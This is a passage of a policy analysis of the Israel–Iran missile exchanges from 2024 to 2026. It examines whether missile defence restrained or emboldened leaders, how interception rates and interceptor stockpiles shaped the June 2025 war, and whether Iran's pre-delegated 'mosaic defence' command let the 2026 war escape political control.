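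Richemond-Barak and Feinberg (2016), in *The Irony of the Iron Dome*, address Israel's behaviour more directly. They found that in wars without Iron Dome, rockets killed more Israeli civilians on average and Israel used more force. But they compared only a few wars and relied on civilian deaths per rocket fired. That figure falls if militants fire more rockets, even when just as many people die, and their own data suggest that deploying Iron Dome can lead to more rocket fire.

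Good defences against rockets gave Israel the option of holding back, but its leaders did not always take it. The Strategy Bridge's *The Strategic Implications of Effective Population Defense Against Ballistic Missiles* argued that Israel had no option except escalation when its towns were exposed to rockets. Bermant (2026), in *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War*, credits Iron Dome with sparing Israel a ground offensive in Gaza in 2012. Yet Israel sent troops into Gaza in 2014, when the system's reported success rate had risen from 84 to 91 percent.

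Missile defence also made restraint more likely in 2024 by giving the United States influence over Israel. Israel needed American ships, aircraft and diplomacy to stop a large salvo, so it had more reason to heed Biden's warning that it would be on its own.

### Do good defences make leaders readier to attack?

Missile defence reduces the harm a country suffers when attacked, which also makes it less risky for that country to start a conflict. Bermant accepts that missile defence restrained Israel in April 2024 but thinks it had the opposite effect in June 2025, because by then Israel was confident that it could absorb Iran's retaliation with manageable civilian casualties. *Iron Dome*, an opinion piece in the Israeli–Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, argues that missile defence has "radically reduced the cost of going to war" for Israel.

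RANE, a risk analysis company, saw this danger right after the April exchange. Israel had learned that its allies would help shield it and that Iran's ballistic missiles might do less harm than it had feared. Israel had also struck near sensitive nuclear sites without provoking a response. RANE thought that some Israeli governments would take this as encouragement to escalate.

Before Israel's leaders approved the Damascus strike, the intelligence agencies told them that Israel could handle drones launched directly from Iran. If that reassured them, missile defence helped cause the crisis that it later helped contain. But the agencies also thought direct retaliation unlikely, so Israel might have gone ahead without the reassurance.

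Israel's behaviour after its strike of 26 October 2024 offers better evidence. The strike had left Iran's nuclear sites almost undefended, and according to The Jerusalem Post, Israel knew it could now destroy them, but it waited. Hezbollah was still firing at northern Israel hundreds of times a day, and Israeli leaders wanted to remove that threat before risking many more rounds of Iranian missiles. They also wanted a hostage deal with Hamas and expected Trump to be more supportive. Israel held back while it was vulnerable, as the emboldening argument predicts, though it had other reasons too.

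Missile defence could have both effects at different times, making an attack seem less risky before a war and a large reply seem less necessary after an enemy attacks.

### If a missile had killed dozens in April

If one Iranian missile had hit an apartment block on 14 April and killed 40 people, Biden could hardly have told Netanyahu to "take the win". The broad counterstrike was ready, several leaders wanted it, and the strongest argument against it would no longer have applied. Israel would probably have bombed targets across Iran within hours or days. Iran had already warned that its response to another Israeli "mistake" would be "considerably more severe", in a statement quoted by the Stimson Center.

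If Iran's April 2024 attack had killed dozens of people, a large Israeli reply would have been much more likely, but the closest real case suggests that Israel could still have chosen its targets and paused afterwards. When a Hezbollah rocket killed 12 children in July 2024, Israel responded by killing one commander and did not begin its main campaign against Hezbollah until September. The comparison isn't exact, because Israel and Hezbollah had already been fighting for months, whereas Iran had never attacked Israel from its own territory before April.

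Researchers could test whether low casualties restrain retaliation by comparing attacks that were equally large but, by chance, killed different numbers of people. If Israel responds mainly to harm, it should retaliate more heavily after the deadlier attacks. The United Nations reports on Gaza contain the necessary details, including casualties and times accurate to five minutes. For April 2024, the most useful document would be the counterstrike plan of 12 April, which might show whether the order to attack depended on Israeli deaths.

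To test whether missile defence emboldens leaders, researchers need evidence from before they attack. Cabinet records could show whether ministers asked how many missiles would get through, and whether a worse forecast would have changed their decision. Researchers could also check whether Israel starts fewer operations when it is short of interceptors. The June 2025 war left Israel's stocks severely depleted, and it still joined the United States in attacking Iran eight months later, but this case is hard to interpret because Washington had first rushed more missile defence batteries to the region.

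## Did control hold in the twelve-day war of June 2025?

Governments decided when the June 2025 war began and when it stopped. But it stayed limited in large part because Israel destroyed most of the launchers Iran needed for a larger reply and because interceptors were running short, rather than because of restraint. Only the exchange between Iran and the United States in the last two days clearly fits calibrated escalation, which means using force at a chosen level to answer an opponent without provoking a much larger reply.

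### A war eight months in preparation

Israel started this war deliberately after months of planning, not because of an accident or a misread signal. Netanyahu ordered the military and intelligence services to begin planning after Iran's attack of October 2024, according to Axios' *Israel's strike on Iran was 8 months in the making* (2025). Iran's missile arsenal was growing fast, and Israel's retaliation that month had weakened Iran's air defences. To Vima's *Inside Operation Narnia, the daring attack Israel feared it couldn't pull off* reports that the Israeli military gathered 120 intelligence and air force officials in November 2024 to choose targets. By December, Israel's leaders were arguing only about when to strike, according to JNS's *The untold story of the Iran war*.

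Rubin writes that Netanyahu presented the decision to Trump in February 2025. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *What Led to the Strike Against Iran’s Nuclear Project?* (2025) dates the government's formal decision to 9 June, four days before the attack. In RAND's terms, the attack was deliberate escalation.

Israel justified the attack partly with intelligence that Iran could build a bomb more quickly if it chose to. US intelligence and the International Atomic Energy Agency had both concluded that Iran had not decided to restart its weapons programme, according to *Twelve days that shook the region* (2025) by ACLED, which collects data on political violence. ACLED suggests that Israel acted mainly because Iran and its allies were unusually weak.

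The US role is disputed. Trump said several times in the days before the attack that he opposed it because it could ruin his nuclear talks with Iran. Two Israeli officials told Axios afterwards that he had been pretending, so that the Iranians on Israel's target list would not move somewhere safer. The US did not confirm this. If the officials were right, the two governments used public statements to mislead Iran, whereas in October 2024 Israel had told Iran roughly what it would hit. Iran would then have less reason to believe later reassurances.

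The first bombs fell at about 3 a.m. Israeli time on 13 June. By 6:25 a.m. some 200 fighters had attacked more than 100 targets in five waves, according to FPRI's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*. Before Iran began its reply, the strikes had killed the people who would normally have organized it: Iran's three most senior military officials, including Salami, the Revolutionary Guards' commander, as well as the head of the Guards' missile force.

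### Iran's reply, 18 hours late

*Shielded by Fire* (Cicurel, 2025), a JINSA study that draws on interviews with Israeli officials, reports that Iran meant to answer with 500 to 1,000 ballistic missiles. Israeli strikes on Iran's missile bases reduced the immediate reply to about 100 drones. The first large wave of missiles came 18 hours after the war began. *Twelve Days of Inferno*, from Al Jazeera Centre for Studies, gives more of Iran's side and similarly puts the drones at about 6 a.m. Tehran time and the missiles at about 9:30 p.m.

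Iran had taken 12 days to answer the Damascus strike and used much of that time for diplomacy. In June 2025 it apparently wanted to answer at once but could not, so the 18-hour delay is poor evidence that its leaders were deliberating.

The planned reply could have changed the war. If 90 percent of the missiles had worked, as in October 2024, and the defenders had stopped 85 percent of those, between 68 and 135 would have landed, more than in the whole twelve days. The defences would probably have stopped less than 85 percent, because crews could not have reloaded during a salvo of that size.

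### How many missiles got through

The published totals differ mostly because they count different things.

| What was counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles launched at Israel | About 500 | FPRI |
| Missiles launched at Israel | 574 | Cicurel |
| Missiles that threatened Israeli territory | 532 | Israeli officials, in Cicurel |
| Missiles the defenders tried to stop | 322 | Cicurel |
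| Missiles intercepted | 273 | Cicurel |
| Direct hits, leaving out open areas | At least 36 | ACLED |
| Hits on populated areas, infrastructure and bases | 49 | Cicurel |
| Impacts identified | 50 to 60 | FPRI |

Israeli officials counted 49 hits, 36 on populated areas and 13 on bases or infrastructure. A JINSA tracker that also used news reports listed up to 57 on populated areas alone. Israel's military censor restricted pictures and reports of impacts, so outsiders cannot tell which count is more accurate.

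On 1 July 2025 Israel's defence ministry said it had intercepted 86 percent of the ballistic missiles Iran launched, Binnie reports in *Israeli MoD says 86% of Iranian ballistic missiles were intercepted*. That figure makes sense only as a share of the missiles the defenders tried to stop, since they ignored those heading for empty land. As a share of all missiles launched, it would mean about 490 interceptions, whereas Cicurel's figure is 273, or 48 percent.

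Even that share depends on what counts as a success. The Al Jazeera Centre for Studies cites an estimate of 257 attempted interceptions, of which 201 succeeded completely, 20 succeeded partly and 36 failed. The success rate is 86 percent if partial successes are included and 78 percent if they are not. Cicurel's later figures give 49 failed interceptions and 49 damaging hits. This suggests that he, or the officials he spoke to, counted every damaging hit as a failed interception and assumed that no attempt failed over open ground.

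ACLED counted 28 people killed by Iran's missiles in Israel, all but one of them civilians, while Cicurel counted at least 31. About 3,000 were injured. Israeli strikes killed more than 1,100 people in Iran. Human rights organizations estimated that at least 40 percent of them, or about 440 people, were civilians, while Iran's health ministry counted roughly 700 civilians.

It is hard to tell from June 2025 how much Israel escalates when an Iranian attack kills dozens. Missiles killed 24 people in Israel in the first four days, but Israel was already bombing Iran heavily every day. According to FPRI, it did bomb Iranian energy sites for the first time on 14 June, in retaliation for missile attacks.

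### Why no salvo matched October 2024

On the first night Iran fired about 200 missiles, as many as in the whole October 2024 attack. But it fired them in six waves averaging 33 missiles each (Cicurel, 2025, *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates*), so defenders could deal with one wave and prepare for the next. Cicurel (2026) calculates in *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* that Iran's missile fire fell by 82 percent over the first five days.

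FPRI traces the fall to the failure of Iran's air defences. Israel had damaged or destroyed the best of them, the S-300s, in 2024. Iran's own systems were poorly connected, and crews lost time passing data from the radars that first detected an aircraft to the missile batteries. Within days Israeli aircraft could stay over western Iran and watch the missile bases.

Iran had built those bases underground to protect its missiles. The tunnels survived, but Iran could launch only one missile at a time from each tunnel, so for a large salvo it had to drive truck-mounted launchers into the open. Many of its missiles also needed fuelling before launch. Israel bombed tunnel entrances, which trapped launchers inside, and attacked the launchers that came out, which gave away their positions when they fired.

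Estimates of how many missile launchers Iran had before the war range from 350 to nearly 500, but both the low and high estimates put the number left at the end at about 100. Israeli drones destroyed around 200 launchers, some shortly before they were due to fire. Iran kept most of its newer, solid-fuelled missiles in the west, where Israel's attacks were heaviest. After the fourth day, it had to rely largely on older, less accurate missiles from central and northern Iran.

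The damage Israel did to Iran's launchers was therefore the main limit on Iran's fire. An analyst who looked only at the size of the salvos could easily mistake the effect of that damage for Iranian restraint and take it as evidence that control held.

From 18 June Iran fired smaller waves more often and across more of the day. It also began using heavier missiles and cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. A larger share of the missiles then got through. Ten of the 27 fired on 22 June hit populated areas, the highest share of the war. By Cicurel's early figures, Israel's interception rate after the change was 83 percent, compared with at least 90 percent for the war as a whole. Smaller salvos can therefore get through Israel's defences too. The better missiles may explain the improvement, but US officials also said that Israel was saving its interceptors by the end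 of the war.

Other countries that keep missiles in tunnels may conclude from the war that they must move their launchers out early in a crisis and fire first. FPRI thinks North Korea, whose air defences are no better than Iran's, could draw this lesson. Its leaders would then have less time to decide than Iran's had.

### How long could the interceptors have lasted?

Arms Control Wonk's *Exhaustion and Inflection* describes a race in which Israel had to destroy Iran's launchers before Iran's missiles used up the defenders' interceptors. Israel publishes nothing about its stocks of Arrow interceptors. The American figures are better known, mostly from officials who spoke to the Wall Street Journal and from US budget documents that FPRI compiled.

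| | THAAD | SM-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fired during the war | More than 150 | About 80 |
| Share of the US stock | About a quarter | Probably a quarter to a third |
| Price of one interceptor | $12.7 million | $8 million to $28 million |
| Total cost | More than $1.9 billion | $640 million to $2.24 billion |
| Planned US purchases in fiscal year 2026 | 37 | 12 of the newest version |

FPRI estimates the cost at between $2.7 billion and $4.7 billion, including Israel's Arrow interceptors. Earlier in 2025, the Trump administration had ended its bombing of the Houthis in Yemen as too expensive after spending a little over $1 billion.

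The number of THAAD interceptors fired is uncertain. Zaid al-Abbadi, a photographer in Jordan, filmed parts of the fighting on five nights, and his videos show 39 interceptors. In *Burn Rate*, Cicurel (2025) extrapolated from these to estimate 92 for the whole war, or about 14 percent of a stock he put at 632. He later adopted the higher figure given by officials.

Replacing the THAAD interceptors used in the war will take years. Breaking Defense's *No THAADs til 2027* (2025) reports that defence analysts expect a gap in deliveries to US forces from July 2023 to April 2027. Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026) reports that the United States had an estimated 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors left by July 2026, after the later, larger war with Iran.

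A simple calculation shows how much longer the June war could have gone on:

days left = (stock before the war − interceptors fired − reserve) ÷ interceptors fired per day.

Firing 150 THAAD interceptors in 12 days is a rate of 12.5 a day, and would leave 482 from a stock of 632. The United States would not have fired all of those, since it also has to consider China and North Korea. The table assumes it would have kept half of its pre-war stock, or 316, in reserve.

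| Assumptions | Days left after 24 June |
|---|---|
| No reserve, same rate of fire | 39 |
| Half kept in reserve, same rate of fire | 13 |
| Half kept in reserve, but only 92 fired in the 12 days | 29 |
| Half kept in reserve, with Iran firing 20 missiles a day instead of 48 | 32 |

SM-3s would have run out sooner. If the 80 used were a quarter to a third of the stock, the United States had 240 to 320 before the war. Keeping half in reserve would have left enough for only 6 to 12 more days. US Navy ships also can't reliably reload these missiles at sea, so they have to return to port.

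The last row of the table is probably the most realistic for THAAD. Cicurel expected Iran to fire fewer than 20 missiles a day if the war continued, and fewer than five by the end of June if its fire kept falling at the usual rate. On these numbers, Israel was winning the race, but it could have lost without the attacks on the launchers. US forces fired about one THAAD interceptor for every four Iranian missiles. If Iran had kept firing 200 missiles a day, as it did on the first night, US forces would have needed 52 interceptors a day and used up half the US stock in six days. Iran had about 2,500 missiles, enough for 12 days at that rate.

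These calculations leave out Israel's Arrow interceptors, which may have been the weak point. The Wall Street Journal reported during the war that Israel was running low on them, and the Israeli military denied it. If the Arrows had run out, THAAD and SM-3 crews would have had to fire at more of the missiles, and every figure in the table would be smaller.

A shortage of interceptors builds up over days and leaders can see it coming, but it doesn't always push them towards peace. At the start of the war, the prospect of a shortage gave Israel a reason to attack Iran's launchers as fast and as heavily as possible. Good defences also gave Israel time to keep bombing. Cicurel argues that Israel's leaders faced no urgent pressure at home to stop, so they could extend their attacks from launchers and command centres to weapons depots and other infrastructure.

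By the last days, Israel had hit most of its planned targets, and Cicurel reports that dwindling munitions and continuing missile strikes made its officials strongly want to end the war. RUSI's *Why Israel and Iran had Decided to Avoid a Long War* adds other reasons for both governments to stop. Israel's refuelling aircraft were few and half a century old, and the war was costing it hundreds of millions of dollars a day. Iran could not stop the bombing, and it feared a larger American attack and the loss of its oil income. These reasons are sensible, but the commentary infers them from circumstances rather than from records of what leaders said.

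### From the American strikes to the ceasefire

The war ended within about two and a half days of the American attack. The times below are in Israeli time, which is seven hours ahead of Washington and half an hour behind Tehran.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 June, 23:00 | Trump makes the final decision to attack, with US forces already on the move |
| 22 June, 01:40 to 02:05 | US forces strike the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan |
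| 22 June, soon afterwards | Trump tells Netanyahu to expect no more American attacks, and his envoy urges Iran to return to talks |
| 23 June, evening | Iran fires 14 missiles at Al Udeid air base in Qatar |
| 24 June, about 01:00 | Trump announces a ceasefire on social media |
| 24 June, 03:00 | Israel carries out its heaviest attacks of the war |
| 24 June, 03:30 | Deadline set by Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, for Israel to stop |
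| 24 June, 07:00 | The ceasefire is due to begin |
| 24 June, 07:06 and 10:25 | Iran fires more missiles, by Israel's account |
| 24 June, afternoon | Trump demands that Israeli aircraft turn back, and Israel limits its reply to one radar site |

Taylor, Davies and Hudson report in *How Donald Trump pivoted from bombing Iran to announcing a ceasefire* that Trump's defence secretary gave him a last chance to call off the American strikes less than three hours before they began. Trump began looking for a ceasefire soon after watching the bombs hit. His envoy, Steve Witkoff, told Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, that the United States could do much more but wanted peace.

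Iran waited more than a day and a half before attacking the US base in Qatar, and its intent was easy to understand. It warned Qatar and the United States hours ahead, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Twelve days that shook the Middle East*. Troops took shelter and Qatar cleared its airspace. Eisenstadt, in his Washington Institute article, points out that the base's usual aircraft had left weeks earlier, and that Iran fired 14 missiles to match the 14 bombs American B-2s had dropped. The match is imperfect because a US submarine had also launched more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan. Fourteen missiles were too few to overwhelm the defences, and Eisenstadt thinks Iran intended this.

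US and Qatari crews shot down 13 of the 14 missiles Iran fired at Al Udeid air base. Trump said they let the last one go because it was heading somewhere harmless, but Cicurel reports that it damaged a communications dome worth $15 million. Nobody was hurt. Iran relied much less on the other side's interceptors to limit the harm than it had in April 2024, because even if all 14 missiles had landed, they would have hit a base that had been warned. This makes Al Udeid much better evidence of Iranian restraint than the 2024 attacks.

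The ceasefire was less orderly. Trump announced it before either government had confirmed it, and Vice President JD Vance seemed surprised by the news during a television interview. The two sides were also working to different deadlines. Under Trump's plan, Iran would stop first and Israel 12 hours later. Araghchi wrote that there was no agreement, but that Iran would stop if Israel did so by 4 a.m. Tehran time, as Arab News' *A whirlwind 48 hours* recounts.

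Israel used the remaining hours to attack. Michigan Public's *Israel was once deterred from striking Iran* (2025) reports that Israel's 3 a.m. raids on central Tehran were the heaviest of the war, and Israel said they killed hundreds of security personnel. Iran fired several salvos after Araghchi's deadline. Israel accused it of firing the last one six minutes after the ceasefire began, and two more missiles three hours later. Iran at first denied firing during the ceasefire, and later said Israel had kept bombing until 9 a.m.

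Israel then sent aircraft for a large retaliatory strike. Trump told reporters he was unhappy with both countries but "really unhappy with Israel", and posted a demand that Israel bring its pilots home. He repeated the demand to Netanyahu by phone from Air Force One. Israel destroyed a radar near Tehran and cancelled the rest of the strike.

Trump's intervention worked partly because Israel was using jets. An Israeli mission to Iran took about five hours on average, which left time for him to post angrily and make a phone call while the jets were in the air. If Israel had replied with ballistic missiles, they would have landed within about 12 minutes of launch, and Trump could not have stopped them.

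It also worked because Israel needed the United States. For a few hours on 24 June, Trump came close to being the arbiter that, in Scharre's view, war lacks. He was not neutral, since he had ordered the bombing of Iran two days earlier, and he had influence over Israel largely because he could withhold interceptors, aircraft and political support. Two rivals without an outside power in this position would have to stop by themselves.

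### What stayed out of the war

Iran had long threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz, or to attack US bases in the Gulf, if anyone struck its nuclear sites. About a fifth of the oil the world consumes passes through the strait. During the war Iran left the strait open and attacked only one US base, one time. *Israel–Iran War*, published by the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, attributes this limited response to American *escalation dominance*, meaning that the United States could beat Iran at any higher level of fighting. Trump had also left it unclear whether he would try to overthrow the Iranian government. Iran did show restraint, though out of fear, because it could have disrupted oil shipping and chose not to.

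Hezbollah's absence is weaker evidence of control, since Israel had badly damaged the group in 2024. The militias in Iraq also stayed out, and the Houthis did little. ACLED judges that Iran's allies were either unable or unwilling to give meaningful help. Iran had much less allied force to hold back than in April 2024.

The United States chose to keep its part in the war small. Its forces attacked on one night and then stopped, although they could have continued for weeks.

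Attacks hit leaders, scientists and cities. Israel killed more than 30 senior commanders and at least 11 nuclear scientists. It killed Iran's new wartime chief of staff four days after his appointment. FPRI writes that Israel deliberately left Iran's political leaders alone in its opening attack, but the Al Jazeera Centre for Studies reports that it later tried to bomb a meeting attended by the president and the speaker of parliament. Any limit on killing politicians may have lasted only a few days.

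Iran fired at cities, which it had mostly avoided in 2024. One missile attack brought down an 11-storey apartment building in Bat Yam, south of Tel Aviv. Some of these hits may have been errors, since many Israeli military sites stand in built-up areas and Iran was using its less accurate missiles. But Iran also fired cluster munitions at populated areas at least three times, which is hard to explain as poor aim.

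### Does "calibrated" describe the war?

MP-IDSA makes the best case that control held. Iran attacked an oil refinery in Haifa after Israel bombed the South Pars gas field, and hit the Weizmann Institute of Science after Israel attacked Iran's nuclear research centres. On this view, Iran responded to each attack by hitting the same kind of target, to show that it would go as far as Israel and no further.

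The timing is less clear than this suggests. MP-IDSA dates the Haifa attack to 14 June, the same day as South Pars, while the Al Jazeera Centre for Studies dates it to 16 June and calls it a reply to the bombing of a Tehran oil depot. Israel described its own attacks on energy sites as retaliation for Iranian missiles. Retaliation in kind limits a war only if someone stops adding new types of target. Here each side could say it was only answering the other, while the list of targets grew to include refineries, laboratories and a state broadcaster.

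Iran's first plan, a salvo of 500 to 1,000 missiles, does not fit the description either, because it would have been several times larger than anything Iran had fired before. Israel's opening attack was limited in some ways, but it was meant to cripple Iran's forces and nuclear programme rather than to retaliate for a particular attack.

Even in the last two days, control held only in part. Iran's reply to the United States on 23 June was carefully measured, but a quarter of the missiles it fired at Israel that day hit populated areas, one of the highest shares of the war. The same day Israel carried out what its military called its most extensive attacks on Tehran so far. One hit Evin Prison, where Iran holds many political prisoners, and killed more than 70 people, including inmates and visiting relatives. The raids were heavier the following night, after Trump had announced peace.

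Eisenstadt is right that governments kept the war limited in intensity, scope and duration, but they limited each by different means. The scope stayed narrow largely because Iran and the United States chose not to widen it. Iran's missile fire weakened mostly because Israel destroyed its launchers. The war was short because Israel had hit most of its targets, interceptors were running low, Iran could not defend its skies, and the American president wanted the war to end. With more interceptors, or a president willing to let Israel continue, the same leaders could have fought for much longer while keeping full control of their forces.

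## Did the limited exchanges prevent a larger war?

The limited exchanges probably helped to contain the crises of 2024, but at most they postponed a larger war. On 28 February 2026, eight months after the twelve-day war, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at US allies across the Gulf, and closed the Strait of Hormuz. A ceasefire began on 8 April and collapsed on 8 July.

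One interpretation is that calibrated escalation worked as long as leaders wanted limits, and that the 2026 war was a political choice. Another is that calibration helped prepare the larger war, because both sides learned from each limited round how to strike harder, and the rounds suggested that the consequences of attacking Iran would be bearable. The evidence supports parts of both interpretations, and neither assumes that automated systems escalated the conflict beyond human control.

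### A war that leaders chose

Published accounts describe weeks of lobbying and diplomacy before the 2026 attack on Iran. Netanyahu lobbied Trump early in the year for a joint attack aimed at Iran's leaders. The United States then assembled its largest force in the region since 2003, while its negotiators were still meeting Iran's. Israeli intelligence reportedly did much to persuade Trump. He gave the order aboard Air Force One at 3:38 p.m. Washington time on 27 February, and the first strikes came about nine and a half hours later.

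In RAND's terms this was deliberate escalation, as in June 2025. No missile, false alarm or automatic response set this off. Trump said he wanted to bring down the Iranian government, and he cited its support for Hamas and Hezbollah and its killing of protesters that winter. Those reasons had little to do with how the earlier exchanges had gone.

Iran had mostly kept to limits until then. In *Iran's new leaders are taking risks their predecessors avoided*, Al Lawati describes Khamenei as preferring calibrated retaliation, both after the killing of Soleimani in 2020 and after the American strikes of June 2025. So the limits failed when one side decided to remove the other's leader, roughly as the control reading would predict.

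The view that exchanges stayed small because leaders wanted limits is hard to disprove, since any larger exchange can be attributed to leaders no longer wanting them. This view doesn't explain why leaders changed their minds, and the earlier exchanges may be part of the reason.

### How each round prepared the next

| Round | What it changed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Iran's slow drones gave Israel hours of warning | In October Iran fired only ballistic missiles |
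| October 2024 | Israel wrecked Iran's best air defences | In June 2025 Israeli aircraft could stay over western Iran within days |
| June 2025 | Israel killed Iran's top commanders, and Iran's one attack on a US base hurt nobody | In 2026 the attackers killed the supreme leader on the first day, and Iran had already given its units their orders |

The loss of Iran's air defences is the best-supported step in this sequence of events. By damaging them in October 2024, Israel's limited reply removed an obstacle to the much larger attack that Netanyahu was about to start planning.

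It is harder to show that the earlier exchanges made war with Iran look low-risk. An American planner could reasonably have thought so after June 2025, when Iran left the strait open and answered the bombing of its nuclear sites with 14 missiles and a warning. The small scale of that reply and the warning reduced the danger of escalation, but they also meant that the United States suffered little harm for attacking Iran. Reports of Trump's decision emphasize Israeli intelligence, however, and showing that Iran's limited reply in 2025 influenced him would require records of what his advisers expected Iran to do.

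The evidence about what Iran learned is better. FPRI (2025) argued that the June war had revealed the limits of Iran's deterrence, and Iran's leaders seem to have agreed. An Iranian insider told the Financial Times that Khamenei and his commanders began a detailed plan for regional war after June 2025, including attacks on energy facilities and disruption of air travel. "We had no choice but to escalate and start a big fire," he said, in a report carried by The Irish Times as *Iran executes Khamenei’s plan to spread regional war* (2026). The Algemeiner's *Iran’s New Military Plan Is Regime Survival Through Regional Escalation* (2026) describes the aim as disrupting the world economy so that Washington would shorten the war.

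Khamenei warned that "this time it will be a regional war", as ACAPS's *Anticipating Possible US Strikes on Iran* (2026) recorded less than three weeks before the attack. The threat did not deter Trump. Iran had also made threats against the strait and the Gulf bases before June 2025 and then barely acted on them, which may have made the later warning less believable.

This does not show that Iran or Israel would have done better to fight without limits in 2024. In a full war that April, Israel would have faced Hezbollah with most of its arsenal intact and Iran with working S-300 air defenses. The delay spared people on both sides for a time, but it hurt Iran militarily more than it hurt its enemies. Trump's return to office and the protests in Iran, neither of which the exchanges caused, also made war more likely.

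### Orders given in advance

Iran entered the 2026 war with a command system built to survive the loss of its leaders. It relied on pre-delegated authority, meaning that lower commanders had advance permission to fire if they lost contact with their leaders.

Iran calls the system "mosaic defence". The Revolutionary Guards developed it in the mid-2000s, after watching Iraq's centralized army collapse during the American invasion. Mohammad Ali Jafari, who led the Guards from 2007 to 2019, divided the command into 31 provincial commands that could each fight alone, according to The National's *Iran’s 'mosaic defence'* (2026). CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre, reports that each has its own intelligence staff, supplies, and stocks of missiles and drones.

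After June 2025, Khamenei also ordered four levels of successors for each post he filled, according to New York Times reporting summarized in Annahar's *Iran’s supreme leader’s inner circle mobilizes for war and leadership succession scenarios*. Reza Talaeinik, a deputy defence minister, said on television that each figure in the command structure had named successors across three ranks.

The system faced a severe test on its first day, when strikes hit three gatherings of senior officials within half a minute, killing Khamenei, the Guards' commander, the defence minister and the armed forces' chief of staff. Cyberattacks disrupted government communications and cut internet traffic to as little as 1 percent of normal. Iran still began firing back within hours. In June 2025, when orders still came from the top, similar killings had helped delay the first large wave of missiles by 18 hours.

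Two senior Iranian officials then said that the government was not directing its forces. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told Al Jazeera on 1 March that military units were "independent and somewhat isolated" and were acting on "general instructions given to them in advance". He was explaining why Iranian drones had hit the port of Duqm in Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. Ada Derana's *Iran FM* (2026) quotes him as saying that the attack "was not our choice" and that the government had told the armed forces to choose targets carefully.

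On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologized to Iran's neighbours for attacks that he said had happened because the forces were "leaderless and had to act independently", according to MIA's *Iranian president apologizes for strikes on neighbouring countries* (2026).

### Did these orders widen the war beyond what leaders intended?

Khamenei almost certainly intended a regional war, so the officers who attacked the Gulf states were generally following orders. They may have exceeded those orders in choosing some individual targets, and the leaders who survived Khamenei had trouble narrowing the war once it had begun.

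Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026) argues against Pezeshkian's account. Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the United Arab Emirates on the first day, slightly more weapons than in its whole April 2024 attack on Israel. It also attacked Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours. Isolated units acting on impulse could hardly have managed that. BB.LV's *Operation Madman* (2026) cites six Iranian officials who told the New York Times that Khamenei had ordered his forces to spread the war if Iran was attacked again, especially if he died.

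This shows that the attacks followed a plan, but not that anyone could still change it. If the targets and timings were set beforehand, the first day would be large and coordinated even if every senior commander were dead. Better evidence of whether anyone could change the plan comes from what happened when a leader tried to stop the attacks.

Pezeshkian belonged to a three-man council that was running the country until clerics chose a new supreme leader. The council decided on 6 March that Iran should stop attacking its neighbours unless attacks came from their territory. Hours before he announced this, missiles and drones had disrupted flights in Dubai and threatened a Saudi oil field, and more were in the air as he spoke, according to OPB's *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026). The armed forces' spokesman then said that Iran had attacked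 only countries that had helped the United States. One member of parliament replied to the president that "we have not made a mistake", according to The Nightly's *Hardliners pillory Iranian president after apology to neighbours over attacks*.

That may have been a political refusal rather than a failure of command. The Guards control Iran's ballistic missiles and had answered only to Khamenei, so the president had never been able to give them orders. Six Iranian and regional sources told Reuters that the Guards were now involved in every major decision, The Jerusalem Post reports. The insider who spoke to the Financial Times said units knew their tasks but remained "in total co-ordination with the command centre". He had reason to make Iran look organized, and Araghchi and Pezeshkian had reason to tell angry neighbours that nobody in government had chosen to attack them.

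The clearest candidates for unintended attacks were in Oman and Turkey. Iran gained little by hitting Oman, its own mediator, and a missile that NATO defences shot down over Turkey on 4 March risked drawing in the whole alliance. On 12 March a drone struck fuel tanks at Salalah in Oman. Iran's military headquarters denied responsibility and called the attack "suspicious", according to Shafaq News' *Iran rejects responsibility for Oman port fuel tank attack* (2026). Duqm, another Omani port, is a doubtful example of an unintended target because US warships can refuel and undergo maintenance there, and Iran International reported that Iran openly claimed an attack on the port in July.

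The ceasefire of 8 April suggests that someone could recall Iran's forces, contrary to the warning in Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026) of a military acting on delegated authority "with no one capable of recalling it". State television read out an order to stop firing in the name of Mojtaba Khamenei, the late leader's son and successor, and there were no reports of new attacks in the Gulf the next day. By the time of the ceasefire, Iran had a supreme leader whom the Guards accepted, which it had lacked when Pezeshkian apologized.

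Iran's naval mines were harder to recall, because a mine can detonate without further orders once it is laid, and leaders cannot call it back. Iran reportedly lost track of some it had laid in the Strait of Hormuz, so it could not fully reopen the strait even after agreeing to do so.

This was the closest political leaders came to losing direct control since April 2024. The cause was attacks that killed commanders and cut communications, not automation. Iran had delegated authority because it expected such attacks. When the United States and Israel killed the one man the Guards obeyed, they also removed the person best placed to order the Guards to stop.

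### The exchange of 7–8 June 2026

Three months into this much larger conflict, Iran and Israel fought a round that resembled those of 2024. Iran had warned that it would respond if Israel attacked Dahiyeh, a Beirut suburb and Hezbollah stronghold. After Israel attacked it, Iran fired ballistic missiles at northern Israel on the night of 7 June, for the first time since the ceasefire, and called the operation True Promise V.

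Israel struck air defences and a petrochemical plant in Iran, and Iran fired at Haifa. Iran then announced it was stopping, but threatened a harsher response to any further Israeli attack on Iran or southern Lebanon. Trump spoke to Netanyahu twice within hours and reportedly said, "I think Israel has responded enough." Israel then stopped.

The New Arab's *Inside the deterrence dynamics of Iran's strike on Israel* (2026) compares this attack with Iran's attacks of April and October 2024. All three were short and meant to restore deterrence rather than start a war. The American president pressed Israel to hold back, as Biden had in April 2024. This is good evidence for the first interpretation, because it shows that governments that had just fought a major war could still limit an exchange when they wanted to.

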